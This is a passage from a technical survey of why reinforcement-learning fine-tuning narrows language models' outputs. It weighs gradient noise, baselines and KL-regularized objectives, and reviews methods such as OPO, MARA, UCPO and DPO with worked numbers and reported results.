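The baseline removes nearly all of the drift on prompts that the policy mostly solves. It cuts the variance of the accidental push, averaged over possible groups of eight, by 98% when the policy is right nine times in ten and by 78% when it is right half the time. It does little on hard prompts, where a single lucky success gets almost the full push. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the push on those prompts larger. At the same step size, GRPO's push in the last row is more than twice as large as the push with no baseline.

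Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, describe the remaining randomness with a general formula. They treat each recurring way of answering a prompt as an arm of a bandit and write p for the vector of the arms' probabilities. The change in p over a short time is

dp = (steady change) dt + η√(ν/G) · Σ(p)^(1/2) dW, where Σ(p) = diag(p) − pp^T

G is the number of responses per prompt, ν sets the speed of the diffusion, and dW is random noise. Rad and colleagues take the diffusion form from earlier work by Dang and colleagues (2025). Its matrix Σ(p) is the one geneticists use to model genetic drift. With two answers, the diagonal entries are p(1 − p), so the noise is largest when both answers are equally likely and vanishes as the policy becomes certain. The noise is proportional to 1/√G, so sampling four times as many responses halves it. Normalizing the advantages scales the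 noise by a factor that depends on the current policy.

The formula also shows that drift matters most among answers that the reward does not distinguish. The effect of a consistent difference in reward grows in proportion to the number of updates, while the effect of independent sampling noise grows only with the square root of that number. Over a long run, the reward difference will therefore usually outweigh the noise. Drift is not the only force even among answers that the reward does not distinguish, because Rad and colleagues find that exact gradients, which have no sampling noise, also concentrate probability among correct answers.

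Huang and colleagues tested the role of the baseline by running reinforcement learning with and without advantage estimation in otherwise identical settings. Entropy fell consistently less with advantage estimation, although the runs eventually reached similar training rewards. They found the same result on a much smaller model, SmolLM2-360M-Instruct, over 1,200 steps with four samples per prompt.

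This is the most direct evidence that reducing variance protects diversity, but it doesn't rule out other explanations, because removing the baseline also changes how committal the updates are. The bandit experiments showed that two baselines with identical variance can have opposite effects on which answers remain. A cleaner test would hold the baseline fixed and change only the noise, for instance by sampling more responses per prompt.

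### A penalty on lost variety among correct answers

A drop in entropy does not always mean that a policy has lost good answers. For right-or-wrong rewards, Huang and colleagues split the entropy into three parts:

H(π) = h(ρ) + ρ · H(π⁺) + (1 − ρ) · H(π⁻)

Here ρ is the policy's accuracy, and π⁺ and π⁻ are its distributions over correct and incorrect responses. The term h(ρ) is the entropy of whether a response is correct, which is at most one bit. In their experiments, incorrect responses usually had several times the entropy of correct ones. Suppose incorrect responses have 80 bits of entropy and correct ones have 20. Raising accuracy from 30% to 80% then lowers total entropy from 62.9 to 32.7 bits, with no loss of variety among correct responses. Comparing entropy between runs is therefore informative only when their accuracy is similar, so it matters that the rewards in the ablation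 match.

Diversity is lost when π⁺, the distribution over correct responses, narrows. An idealized update, which maximizes reward while staying close to the current policy, multiplies the probabilities of all responses with the same reward by the same factor. It therefore leaves π⁺ unchanged, so any change in π⁺ is a side effect. The ordinary KL penalty limits this side effect, but it also limits the intended shift from wrong responses to correct ones.

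Huang and colleagues designed a conditional KL penalty that applies only to the mixture of correct responses. For each correct response in a group, the program computes log(π/π_ref), subtracts the average over the group's correct responses, and penalizes what remains. A group with fewer than two correct responses adds no penalty.

Suppose the reference model gives each of two correct answers a probability of 4%, and the group contains one of each. If training raises both to 25%, their log-ratios are equal and the conditional penalty is zero. The ordinary penalty would pull both back down. If training instead raises one to 40% and the other to 10%, the log-ratios are 2.30 and 0.92. The conditional penalty then lowers the first answer's reward by 0.69β and raises the second's by the same amount.

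Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with GRPO on MATH, a set of competition problems, using each penalty at several strengths. A strong ordinary penalty severely limited the gain in reward, while the conditional penalty allowed higher rewards and preserved the entropy of correct responses. Over 20 passes through the data, a conditional penalty of strength 1 preserved about as much of that entropy as an ordinary penalty of strength 0.3 and gave consistently higher accuracy.

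They also measured pass@k. Training with no KL penalty gave higher accuracy on problems similar to the training set but led to a severe collapse on harder sets such as Apex 2025. The conditional penalty did better across these tests than an ordinary penalty of similar strength. It did not preserve diversity perfectly, because all responses share the same parameters and an update to one affects the others. The results show that protecting the mixture of correct answers is useful, but not that noise causes its decay, since the penalty would counteract the decay whatever the cause.

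### Three lower-variance baselines

If noise destroys diversity, a baseline with lower variance than the group mean should preserve more of it. Hao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *On-Policy RL with Optimal Reward Baseline*, made the closest thing to a direct test. Their method, OPO, approximates the minimum-variance baseline. Computing the squared gradient lengths that this baseline uses as weights is too expensive, so OPO assumes that they are proportional to the number of tokens:

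b = Σ l_i r_i / Σ l_i, where l_i is the length of response i

Suppose a group contains two correct answers of 1,000 tokens each and two wrong answers of 3,000 tokens each. The average reward is 0.5, but the length-weighted baseline is 2,000/8,000, or 0.25.

OPO differs from common practice in three ways. It uses the new baseline, omits GRPO's division by the standard deviation and takes only one update from each batch of samples, so that the data always come from the current policy. Hao and colleagues tested the third change separately by running GRPO on a 7-billion-parameter model with either one or two updates per batch. The one-update version had clearly higher entropy throughout, even though the two-update version had an entropy bonus, and its responses overlapped less in wording. Yet its pass@16 was only slightly higher on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, at 81.3% against 80.0%,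 and was lower on AIME 2025, at 62.7% against 66.7%.

In the test of the baseline, OPO and GRPO started from the same supervised fine-tuned model and used strictly fresh samples, with eight responses per question and no KL or entropy term. The scores are averages over the last five checkpoints.

| Test | Fine-tuned model | GRPO | OPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, pass@1 | 94.8 | 95.1 | 95.3 |
| MATH-500, pass@8 | 98.4 | 98.2 | 98.5 |
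| AIME 2024, pass@1 | 66.0 | 68.0 | 68.5 |
| AIME 2024, pass@16 | 83.3 | 83.3 | 84.0 |
| AIME 2025, pass@1 | 46.9 | 50.2 | 50.0 |
| AIME 2025, pass@16 | 83.3 | 81.3 | 85.3 |

The two runs had similar entropy and similar overlap in wording, although the OPO policy stayed closer to its starting point. So the entropy gain that Hao and colleagues claim for OPO comes mainly from the strict use of fresh samples. The baseline and the omitted division together give only a small advantage in pass@k at large k. Each AIME set has only 30 problems, so even the four-point gap on AIME 2025 is little more than one problem. In a preliminary run on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, however, OPO maintained higher entropy than Reinforce++, a method whose baseline is the average reward of the whole batch.

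It is also unclear how much OPO reduced variance, because Hao and colleagues tracked reward, entropy and KL divergence but not the variance of the gradient. *The Optimal Token Baseline* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) disputes OPO's assumption that longer responses have larger gradients. Its estimates of squared gradient norms differed widely among responses with the same number of tokens, and within a group, longer responses tended to have smaller gradients. If that holds generally, weighting by length moves the baseline away from the average reward in the wrong direction.

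Their own baseline changes from token to token. At each position t it averages the group's rewards, weighting each response by the gradient noise it has accumulated so far. They estimate the contribution of each token from the model's output probabilities alone:

w = 1 − 2π(sampled token) + Σ π(v)², summed over all tokens v in the vocabulary

If two candidate tokens are equally likely, whichever is sampled has a weight of 0.5. If one has a probability of 99%, sampling it gives a weight of 0.0002 and sampling the other gives 1.96, so unlikely tokens dominate the baseline.

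The resulting runs were much more stable. On Qwen3-8B-Base, the best AIME 2025 score was 30.3%, compared with 25.3% for GRPO. Four responses per prompt performed about as well as 32, with about two-thirds fewer generated tokens. However, Li and colleagues use "collapse" to mean a sudden surge in gradient size followed by a fall in scores, not mode collapse. They treat policy entropy as a supplementary check on stability, and their main scores are averages over 32 attempts. These averages measure pass@1, so they cannot show whether the policy solves a wider range of problems. The runs with four and 32 responses would be a good test of drift if pass@k were reported for them.

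Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Variance*, reduce noise in the baseline itself. With only a few responses per prompt, the average reward for a prompt is a rough estimate. They blend it with the average over the other prompts in the batch:

b = (1 − λ) · (average of the prompt's other responses) + λ · (average over other prompts)

The weight λ is larger when each prompt's average is noisy and smaller when prompts differ greatly in difficulty. Neither average includes the response under evaluation, so the average gradient stays unchanged. Compared with RLOO, the blend reduced measured gradient variance by 11% to 67% across four training runs. It raised pass@1 on mathematics by a relative 2.3% to 5.5% and improved win rates when the team trained a model on a preference reward. Zeng and colleagues mainly evaluate pass@1, win rates and gradient variance, which don't measure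 whether the policy kept more of its alternatives.

That measurement matters because an estimator can reduce the total variance of the gradient and still add to the noise that makes good answers disappear. Suppose a policy answers a prompt correctly four times out of four, the average reward over other prompts is 0.5 and λ is 0.3. RLOO's baseline is 1, so the update is zero. The blended baseline is 0.85, so every response gets an advantage of +0.15. This is self-distillation at 15% strength, and it lets drift among correct answers resume on a prompt where RLOO had stopped it. The effect should fade during training, since Zeng and colleagues found that λ declined as the policy became more certain.

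### Noise as the trigger for a shared collapse

A language model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so accidental drift on one prompt can change its behavior on others. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) simulated this for training without access to correct answers, where the model samples several answers to each problem and is rewarded for those that agree with the majority.

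In the main simulations, each problem has two possible answers, + and −. A problem's logit is the sum of its own parameter and a shared parameter multiplied by a coupling strength λ, which is unrelated to the blending weight above. At the start, half the problems lean towards each answer and the shared parameter is zero. With exact gradients, the two halves would stay balanced and each problem's initial preference would strengthen. Sampling noise moves the shared parameter slightly, which tilts the majority votes on undecided problems, and those votes push the parameter further in the same direction. In runs that collapse, every problem ends with the same answer and accuracy falls to chance, while the reward climbs to its maximum.

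The outcome depends on a race. The shared shift grows only while problems remain undecided, and each problem takes longer to settle when it receives a smaller share of the training. Collapse therefore becomes likely above a critical number of problems:

N_c ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ² ln[F*/F(a)])

δ is the size of the initial disturbance from sampling noise, and a is the strength of the initial preference on each problem. F(a) is how fast training on a problem strengthens the preference on that same problem, and F* is that speed at the edge of the undecided range. With λ = 0.1 and an initial split of 62% to 38% in favour of the preferred answer on each problem, the threshold was about 536 problems. Among runs with 584 problems and identical settings, sampling noise alone determined which collapsed. When every problem started with at least 79% on its preferred answer, no runs collapsed.

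These results support the idea that noise starts a collapse, but they suggest that reducing variance may do little to prevent one, because even a small disturbance is enough once amplification is strong. Noise enters the formula only through a logarithm, so at Ding's measured threshold, doubling the number of problems that a policy can safely train on would take a batch roughly 180 times as large. GRPO also collapsed at the same threshold as REINFORCE with three samples per problem, even though GRPO's baseline makes unanimous groups contribute nothing.

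The amplification occurs because the reward rises with the policy's own agreement, so the threshold does not carry over to training with human preferences or checked answers. Ding also used majority votes to train a small Transformer to compare sums of digits. A version that could not shift all its answers in the same direction never collapsed, and adding a shared bias brought collapse back. In an ordinary version, a bonus for balancing the two answers across the batch prevented the model from giving one answer to everything, but accuracy still fell to chance because the model settled into another shared pattern unrelated to the task.

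## The case that the training objective decides, whatever the estimator

Baselines and sampling noise affect the gradient estimate. A third view is that this estimate matters little, because the objective itself favours a narrow policy and any competent estimator will lead to one. Reducing gradient variance would then change how soon the policy narrows, and adding noise would not prevent it from narrowing. This view is strongest when responses earn different rewards and weaker when several earn the same reward, because the split between them then depends on the reference model or the course of training.

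### The target distribution

The exact solution of the KL-penalized objective takes only a few lines to derive. For a single prompt, write the objective as a sum over responses and take out a factor of −β:

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) = −β Σ π(y) log[ π(y) / (π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β)) ]

The values of π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β) need not add up to one. Dividing them by their total, Z, gives a probability distribution:

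π_target(y) = π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z

The objective then equals −β KL(π ‖ π_target) + β log Z. Z does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the optimal policy is π_target. A small step along the exact gradient also brings the policy closer to π_target, so the target determines the direction of training as well as its endpoint.

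Z cancels in a comparison of two responses, which leaves a simple formula for their odds:

π_target(y₁)/π_target(y₂) = [π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)] · e^((r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β)

The odds depend on the reference model, the gap in reward and β. Gradient variance does not appear.

### Unequal rewards, equal rewards and divided opinion

Suppose the reference model gives two answers equally often, and one scores 0.1 higher than the other. At β = 0.05, the odds in the target are 7.4 to 1 in favour of the higher-scoring answer. They rise to 22,026 to 1 at β = 0.01 and exceed 10⁴³ to 1 at β = 0.001. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) describes β = 0.001 as a common setting. A reward model rarely gives two responses exactly the same score, even if people would find them equally good. When β is low, an accidental difference in score can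 nearly eliminate one of them from the target.

With right-or-wrong rewards, every correct answer has the same exponential factor, so the target keeps their relative odds from the reference model. Suppose the reference model gives one correct answer 45% of the time, another 5% of the time and wrong answers the other 50%. At β = 0.1, the target gives the two correct answers almost exactly 90% and 10%, with less than 0.01% left for wrong ones. The ratio between the correct answers is still nine to one, as it would be at any other β. The objective has not narrowed the mixture of correct answers, but it has preserved an imbalance that may already be severe. If a policy matched this target, 43% of groups of eight responses would not include the rarer answer.

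People can also disagree about which response is better. If 70% prefer one response and 30% prefer another, the Bradley–Terry model represents the split as a reward gap of log(70/30), or 0.85. If the reference model gives both responses equally often, the target's odds of giving the more popular one are (70/30)^(1/β). These odds match the human split at β = 1 but rise to about 4,800 to 1 at β = 0.1. Even a split of 51% to 49% becomes 98% to 2% at β = 0.01.

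A reference model that favors some responses over others also distorts the result. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) show in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that the target reproduces the reward model's preferences when β is 1 and the reference model is uniform over valid responses, which no real language model is. They call the extreme case "preference collapse", where a lopsided reference model leads the policy to disregard some preferences almost entirely. Suppose 70% of people prefer one of two possible responses, but the reference model gives it a probability of only 1%. At β = 1, the target gives it just 2.3%, even though the reward model describes people's preferences perfectly.

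Xiao and colleagues found such imbalances in practice. They sampled pairs of responses from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B and compared the probabilities within each pair. The reference model often gave one response nearly all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward model's preferences were more even. Length may explain part of this, because a response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities and tends to shrink as the response grows. If so, the measurement implies less about diversity of opinion. A view that takes more words to express has less probability in any one wording, but it can be worded in more ways, so its total probability need not be small.

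### What a KL penalty protects

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) made the general argument earlier, in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. Maximizing average reward alone leads to a policy that gives only the highest-scoring responses, even with perfect exploration and a reward that captures human preferences perfectly.

They interpret the KL penalty as changing the problem from reward maximization to Bayesian inference. The reference model is a prior belief about which responses are suitable, the reward is evidence, and the target is the updated belief. A developer has to choose a target and then approximate it, and can fail at either step. Gradient variance affects the approximation, so reducing it cannot fix a badly chosen target.

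Korbak and colleagues credit the KL penalty with maintaining the diversity of the original model. GX-Chen and colleagues dispute that it does so at commonly used strengths. The formula is compatible with both claims because, with any positive β, every response that the reference model can produce keeps some probability in the target, but that probability may be too small for the response ever to appear.

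Some researchers have hoped to protect diversity by replacing the usual reverse KL penalty with forward KL. Forward KL averages log(π_ref/π) over the reference model's responses, so it becomes very large when the policy stops producing something that the reference model often produces. But a flexible distribution can fit data with two peaks under either divergence. GX-Chen and colleagues trace the common rule of thumb that reverse KL settles on one mode while forward KL covers them all to cases in which a simple shape, such as a single bell curve, has to fit both peaks.

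They also derive the target for an objective with a forward KL penalty:

π_forward(y) = β π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y))

Here Λ is the number above the highest reward for which the probabilities add up to one. Correct answers with equal rewards again keep the probability ratio they had under the reference model. Unequal rewards again concentrate the target as β falls, but far less sharply. The table shows the odds in favour of the better of two answers when their rewards differ by 0.1 and the reference model produces them equally often.

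| β | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 7.4 to 1 | 4.2 to 1 |
| 0.01 | 22,026 to 1 | 20 to 1 |
| 0.001 | More than 10⁴³ to 1 | 200 to 1 |

GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that the strength of the penalty, the rewards and the reference probabilities matter more than the direction of the KL. Both targets narrow as β falls, which supports this conclusion. But at β = 0.01 the forward version leaves the second answer almost 5% of the probability, enough for it to appear regularly. The comparison is rough because the same β may not impose an equally strong penalty in both versions.

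A developer cannot choose one β that balances all good answers, because pairs with different rewards and reference probabilities need different values. In one of GX-Chen and colleagues' simulations, an answer with a reward of 0.75 was 6.7 times as likely under the reference model as an answer with a reward of 1. The target distribution gives the two answers equal probability at β = 0.132. It makes the higher-reward answer 1.8 times as likely as the other at β = 0.1 and about ten billion times as likely at β = 0.01.

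An entropy bonus softens the reference model's imbalance. With a bonus of strength η, the target becomes proportional to

π_ref(y)^(β/(β+η)) · e^(r(y)/(β+η))

If η equals β, a nine-to-one ratio between equally rewarded answers falls to three to one. But the bonus also spreads probability over all responses, including wrong and meaningless ones.

### Concentration with exact gradients

Among equally rewarded answers, the target is no narrower than the reference model, yet training often narrows policies on tasks with right-or-wrong rewards. Sampling drift is one explanation, but ordinary gradient steps can cause the same narrowing without sampling noise.

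Suppose a policy has one logit per answer. It gives two correct answers with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.2 and a wrong answer with probability 0.4. With rewards of 1 and 0, the average reward is 0.6. The exact gradient of the average reward pushes each logit by the answer's probability times its advantage:

- More common correct answer: 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16
- Less common correct answer: 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08
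- Wrong answer: 0.4 × (−0.6) = −0.24

The two correct answers have the same advantage, but the policy already gives one of them twice as often, so that one gets twice the push. Its lead grows as its probability grows. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* describes this as a rich-get-richer loop and gives a general formula: the log of the ratio between two answers' probabilities changes at a rate equal to the difference between their pushes.

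We can calculate the full path of the exact gradient in this example. The table gives the probabilities of the two correct answers along that path as accuracy rises.

| Accuracy | More common correct answer | Less common correct answer | Odds between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 20% | 2 to 1 |
| 90% | 69% | 21% | 3.2 to 1 |
| 99% | 88% | 11% | 8.1 to 1 |
| 99.9% | 96% | 4% | 23 to 1 |

The less common answer's probability rises slightly while the wrong answer is losing most of its own, then declines slowly towards zero. After t steps, it is eventually proportional to 1/√t. If GRPO could compute the standard deviation exactly, dividing by it would multiply all three pushes by the same factor. The policy would then follow the same path faster, and the less common answer's probability would decline in proportion to 1/t.

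Rad and colleagues prove a general version of this result for GRPO without sampling noise. With any number of correct answers, the one that starts with the highest probability eventually ends up with all the probability, unless there is an exact tie for first place. A correct answer's share of the probability on correct answers grows only while it exceeds the chance that two randomly drawn correct responses give the same answer. With shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, that chance is 38%, so only the leading answer gains. Probability spreads more evenly across the wrong answers, because training pushes the most common one down the most.

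However, this outcome depends on the update rule. Natural gradient divides the push on each answer by that answer's probability, which leaves only the advantages of +0.4, +0.4 and −0.6. The probabilities of the two correct answers then grow by the same factor, so training ends with two-thirds of the probability on one and one-third on the other. Rad and colleagues get the same dynamics by adding a KL penalty that ties each new policy to the current one instead of to a fixed reference model.

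Both rules maximize the same average reward with zero gradient variance, yet they reach different final policies. This counts against the claim in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* that maximizing average reward leads to collapse whatever the optimization algorithm. Every split between the two correct answers maximizes average reward, so the objective allows collapse but does not require it. In this example, collapse comes from the feedback that plain gradient steps create when each answer has its own logit. With a KL penalty to the fixed reference model, a long enough run with exact gradients would return the ratio of the two answers' probabilities to its value under that model.

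Natural gradient is less dependable when a program has to sample, as in Chung and colleagues' bandit. With plain gradients, feedback can amplify sampling noise. In *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) simulated GRPO on a small problem with three correct outputs. When the policy started with equal probability on every output, exact gradients would have kept the correct ones tied. With samples, GRPO amplified whichever correct output appeared more often by chance, and the policy collapsed onto an arbitrary one of the three. Less noise would have made the initial imbalance smaller, but the feedback would still have enlarged it.

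### Tests that change the objective

If the objective determines diversity, changing it should restore diversity even when the estimator stays much the same. GX-Chen and colleagues tested this with mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), which alters the rewards so that the target gives equal probability to all good responses. The program chooses a threshold for a good reward. Among the sampled responses that pass it, the program picks the one that the reference model finds most likely, which serves as an anchor z. Every response y that passes then gets the reward

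r(z) + β(log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y))

The extra term cancels the reference model's preference between good responses, and it can be very small. If the reference model favors one of two correct answers by nine to one and β = 0.01, raising the rarer answer's reward from 1 to 1.022 changes the target from a nine-to-one ratio to an even split.

In their simplest experiment, GX-Chen and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-3B to produce 1 or 2 at random, and gave a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. With the ordinary objective, all but one of the runs collapsed onto a single number across a range of β values. With MARA, many runs learned the format and still produced both numbers almost equally often.

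This is good evidence that a different objective can keep a policy diverse, but it fits less well with the idea that the original target caused the collapse. Both numbers earned the same reward, so the original target kept the ratio of their probabilities under the base model. Most of the collapsed runs settled on 1, which was more likely under the base model, but the others settled on 2. The target never favours the less likely of two equally rewarded answers, so sampling noise must have helped determine the outcome of those runs.

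They next trained Qwen3-1.7B on open-ended chat requests with a reward model. MARA used an RLOO-style update, so comparing it with ordinary RLOO is a fairly clean test of the objective. In the table, a second reward model scores quality, and the last column is the average number of functionally different responses.

| Method | Quality | Wording diversity | Semantic diversity | Distinct responses |
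|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.17 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

MARA improved quality and variety of wording, but semantic diversity stayed below its starting level and was no better than with RLOO. Only the forward version clearly increased the number of distinct responses, and even that gain is uncertain given standard errors of about 0.25. MARA adjusts the probabilities of individual responses, so it can make several wordings of one idea equally likely without making a different idea more likely. Similarly, in two drug-design tasks, adding MARA to REINVENT, an established method for training molecule generators, raised the average number of unique high-scoring molecules by 4% to 12% but hardly changed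 measures of broader structural variety.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes a larger change, inverse probability scaling. It divides each reward by the frequency of that outcome in the sampled group, with a lower limit on the frequency to prevent extreme values. If exact probabilities are used instead of sampled frequencies, the average update is the gradient of Σ r(o) log p(o), where p(o) is the probability of outcome o. This sum is largest when each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward, so the method replaces the objective of maximizing average reward. In the example with probabilities of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, the pushes change from 0.16, 0.08 and −0.24 to 0.2, 0.6 and −0.8. The rarer correct answer now gains faster than the more common one, and both eventually reach a probability of one half.

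The main test used HypoSpace, a set of puzzles whose valid answers are all known. All methods had the same sampling budget, the same rewards and a KL penalty to the pretrained model. The figures are the percentage of all valid answers that the trained policies produced, averaged over five runs.

| Method | Causal graphs | 3D structures | Boolean programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 16.0 | 31.6 | 9.5 |
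| FlowRL | 12.8 | 26.9 | 10.7 |
| GRPO with inverse probability scaling | 43.9 | 90.0 | 60.7 |

These gains are much larger than MARA's, and they probably came with a noisier gradient, because dividing by a small estimated frequency magnifies sampling error. With one setting of the lower limit, recovery on the causal puzzles was 43.9% for groups of 16, 25.6% for groups of 32 and 42.2% for groups of 64. Something other than low gradient variance evidently preserved diversity in these runs. FlowRL also aims to match a distribution over outcomes instead of maximizing average reward, but it did no better than GRPO on two of the three tasks, so a target that is more diverse in theory is not enough to preserve diversity.

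Inverse probability scaling also depends on recognizing when two responses reach the same outcome. That is easy for a puzzle with a short list of valid answers. In open-ended writing, every response in a group may be a different string, so all have the same frequency and the scaling favours none. Even when outcomes are easy to identify, the responses that reach each one can lose variety. In a grid task with two equally rewarded destinations, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by seven, a policy trained using GRPO with an entropy bonus almost always ended at the first. With inverse probability scaling, the policy still reached both destinations but collapsed onto a few paths to each.

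The method also did well on molecules, but the baseline there is hard to trust. On the ALL-AMIDE task, the scaled method found 1,478 high-scoring molecules and REINVENT found one. GX-Chen and colleagues report 5,433 for REINVENT on a task of the same name. They must have used more than the first experiment's 5,000 scoring evaluations, but that alone seems unlikely to explain such a gap.

Lochab and colleagues' method, uniform-correct policy optimization (UCPO), targets an even spread over correct responses. Its objective for each prompt is

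log Z_c − τ · KL(u ‖ q)

Z_c is the total probability of a correct response, q is the policy's distribution over correct responses, u is the uniform distribution over them, and τ sets the strength of the penalty. In practice, UCPO starts from GRPO's advantages, keeps the total for correct responses unchanged, and moves some of it to the less likely ones. If a group contains two correct responses with relative probabilities of 80% and 20%, GRPO gives each response half of the total, while UCPO at τ = 0.5 gives 35% to the more likely response and 65% to the less likely one.

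Lochab and colleagues trained three models on 10,000 competition-style mathematics problems, with no KL penalty to a reference model. They compared UCPO with GRPO and five methods designed to preserve diversity. The scores are averages over five benchmarks, and the last column gives the best result among the diversity-preserving methods.

| Model | Pass@1, GRPO | Pass@1, UCPO | Pass@64, GRPO | Pass@64, UCPO | Pass@64, best alternative |
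|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 41.8 | 39.7 | 74.8 | 78.3 | 77.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 47.4 | 47.6 | 79.7 | 83.3 | 83.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.1 | 33.9 | 68.4 | 73.2 | 72.4 |

UCPO raised pass@64 by 3.5 to 4.8 points over GRPO, but lowered pass@1 by about two points on the smallest model and by almost nothing on the others. The best alternatives came within one point of UCPO on pass@64 but had lower pass@1. UCPO's correct solutions also differed more from one another. The share of mathematical expressions found in only one correct solution rose from 0.182 with GRPO to 0.215 with UCPO. An entropy bonus on the whole policy lowered this share to 0.154, which suggests that the extra entropy did not produce different correct methods.

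Lochab and colleagues say that the original objective does not favor one correct answer over another, and they attribute the model's concentration on particular answers to sampling and feedback. As with the conditional KL penalty, UCPO's success is better evidence that the remedy works than that any diagnosis is correct.

Xiao and colleagues obtained a more ambiguous result on human preferences. They replaced the KL penalty with −log π(y), which amounts to an entropy bonus. The target distribution is then proportional to e^r and reproduces the reward model's preferences exactly. Because this version produced unnatural text, they applied it only to responses with sufficiently high probability under the reference model and kept the KL penalty for the rest. They trained this restricted version and the standard KL-penalized version with PPO on a public preference dataset. The restricted version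 reduced a measure of the mismatch between the policy's preferences and the reward model's from 2.23 to 1.57 on Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 on OPT-1.3B.

Yet the reported entropy was lower than with the ordinary KL penalty in all 18 combinations of model and settings. The values are so small that they are probably averages per token. The new policies also wrote much longer responses, often about twice as long, so their entropy per response may have risen. Either way, matching people's preferences between pairs of responses does not necessarily make text more varied.

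### Stopping before the optimum

The main objection to this position is that no developer trains a policy to its exact optimum. No training run will reach target odds of 10⁴³ to 1, so the path training takes and the point where it stops should matter more than the optimum.

Suppose a policy with a single logit chooses between two equally likely answers with a reward gap of 0.1, and follows the exact gradient with a step size of 1. At the start, the policy equals the reference model, so the KL penalty has zero gradient and β has no effect. The better answer reaches odds of 10 to 1 after about 145 steps with no penalty, 169 steps at β = 0.01 and 207 steps at β = 0.02. The optimal odds are 22,026 to 1 at β = 0.01 and 148 to 1 at β = 0.02, but a run of 150 steps would end with similar odds under either. Progress then slows sharply, and at β = 0.01 the odds take about 26,000 steps to reach 1,000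 to 1.

Experience with real models is consistent with this. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that explicit KL penalties often make little difference compared with stopping training once the policy is a set distance from the reference model. It cites a finding that, at the same distance, the penalty allows a higher score from the reward model but does not improve the true reward that the score approximates. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their Bayesian interpretation does not explain why, in earlier experiments, average reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence throughout training.

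The target still matters when training stops early. Xiao and colleagues argue that early stopping can reduce the bias but not remove it, because training is still heading towards a biased target. In the two-answer example, the policy becomes noticeably lopsided long before it approaches the optimum. GX-Chen and colleagues also compared checkpoints from different points in training on the task with 1 and 2. For both directions of KL, MARA's checkpoints matched the rewards of ordinary training and produced more diverse valid answers, so changing the target also helped when training stopped early.

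## Low-variance methods in use and the biases some of them add

Training stops before the policy reaches the target distribution, so the final policy depends on the path training takes, which the gradient estimator can change. Some methods reduce variance without changing the average gradient, but others do change it, and this bias may favour responses that the policy already gives often. If the bias causes the loss of diversity, a developer can remove it and keep the low variance.

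### Direct preference optimization

DPO never samples from the policy, and a random batch of its stored preference pairs gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient over the whole dataset. If DPO systematically narrows the policy's outputs, the cause would therefore have to be mainly the loss or the data.

The DPO loss depends only on how far the preferred response has gained on the rejected one. It falls even when both become less likely, as long as the rejected response loses proportionally more. Researchers use the term "likelihood displacement" for a drop in the preferred response's probability. This cannot happen if every response has its own logit, because a DPO step then raises one logit, lowers another and leaves the rest unchanged. But a language model uses the same parameters for all its responses, so a step also changes the logits of responses that no labeller compared.

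Suppose one parameter θ controls politeness. A curt reply, a polite reply and an effusive reply have logits of 0, θ and 3θ, so they are equally likely at θ = 0. A labeller prefers the polite reply to the curt one, and DPO raises θ. At θ = 1 the polite reply is 2.7 times as likely as the curt one, but its own probability has dropped from 33% to 11%. The curt reply has 4%, and the effusive reply, which the labeller never saw, has 84%. Entropy has fallen from 1.58 to 0.76 bits. Every step followed the exact gradient, so a better estimator would not have helped. Displacement does not always narrow a policy, because entropy could rise if the lost probability went to many different replies.

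Having only one label per pair can cause a different problem. The loss −log σ(z) keeps falling as z grows, so a flexible enough policy would widen the gap between the two responses indefinitely. β affects how fast the gap widens but doesn't limit it, and only stopping early keeps the rejected response's probability from approaching zero. If ten people judge the same pair and split seven to three, the loss is instead lowest at a finite gap.

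### Estimating likelihoods in LLaDA 1.5

DPO needs sampling when the model cannot compute the probability of a response. *LLaDA 1.5* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem for an 8-billion-parameter diffusion language model. To estimate a response's log-probability, the team hides a random share of its words, measures how well the model predicts them, and averages the results over several masking levels and several random masks. This estimates a lower bound on the log-probability, which the team treats as close enough. The DPO loss needs four such estimates for each pair because it compares two responses under two models. The quantity inside the loss, which the team calls the preference score, contains the noise from all four estimates.

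Their method, variance-reduced preference optimization (VRPO), reduces that noise in three ways. The simplest is to use more samples, eight for each estimate by default. VRPO also gives every sample its own masking level. If V₁ is the variance between masking levels and V₂ is the variance between masks at one level, the variance of an estimate is

V₁/(number of levels) + V₂/(total number of masks)

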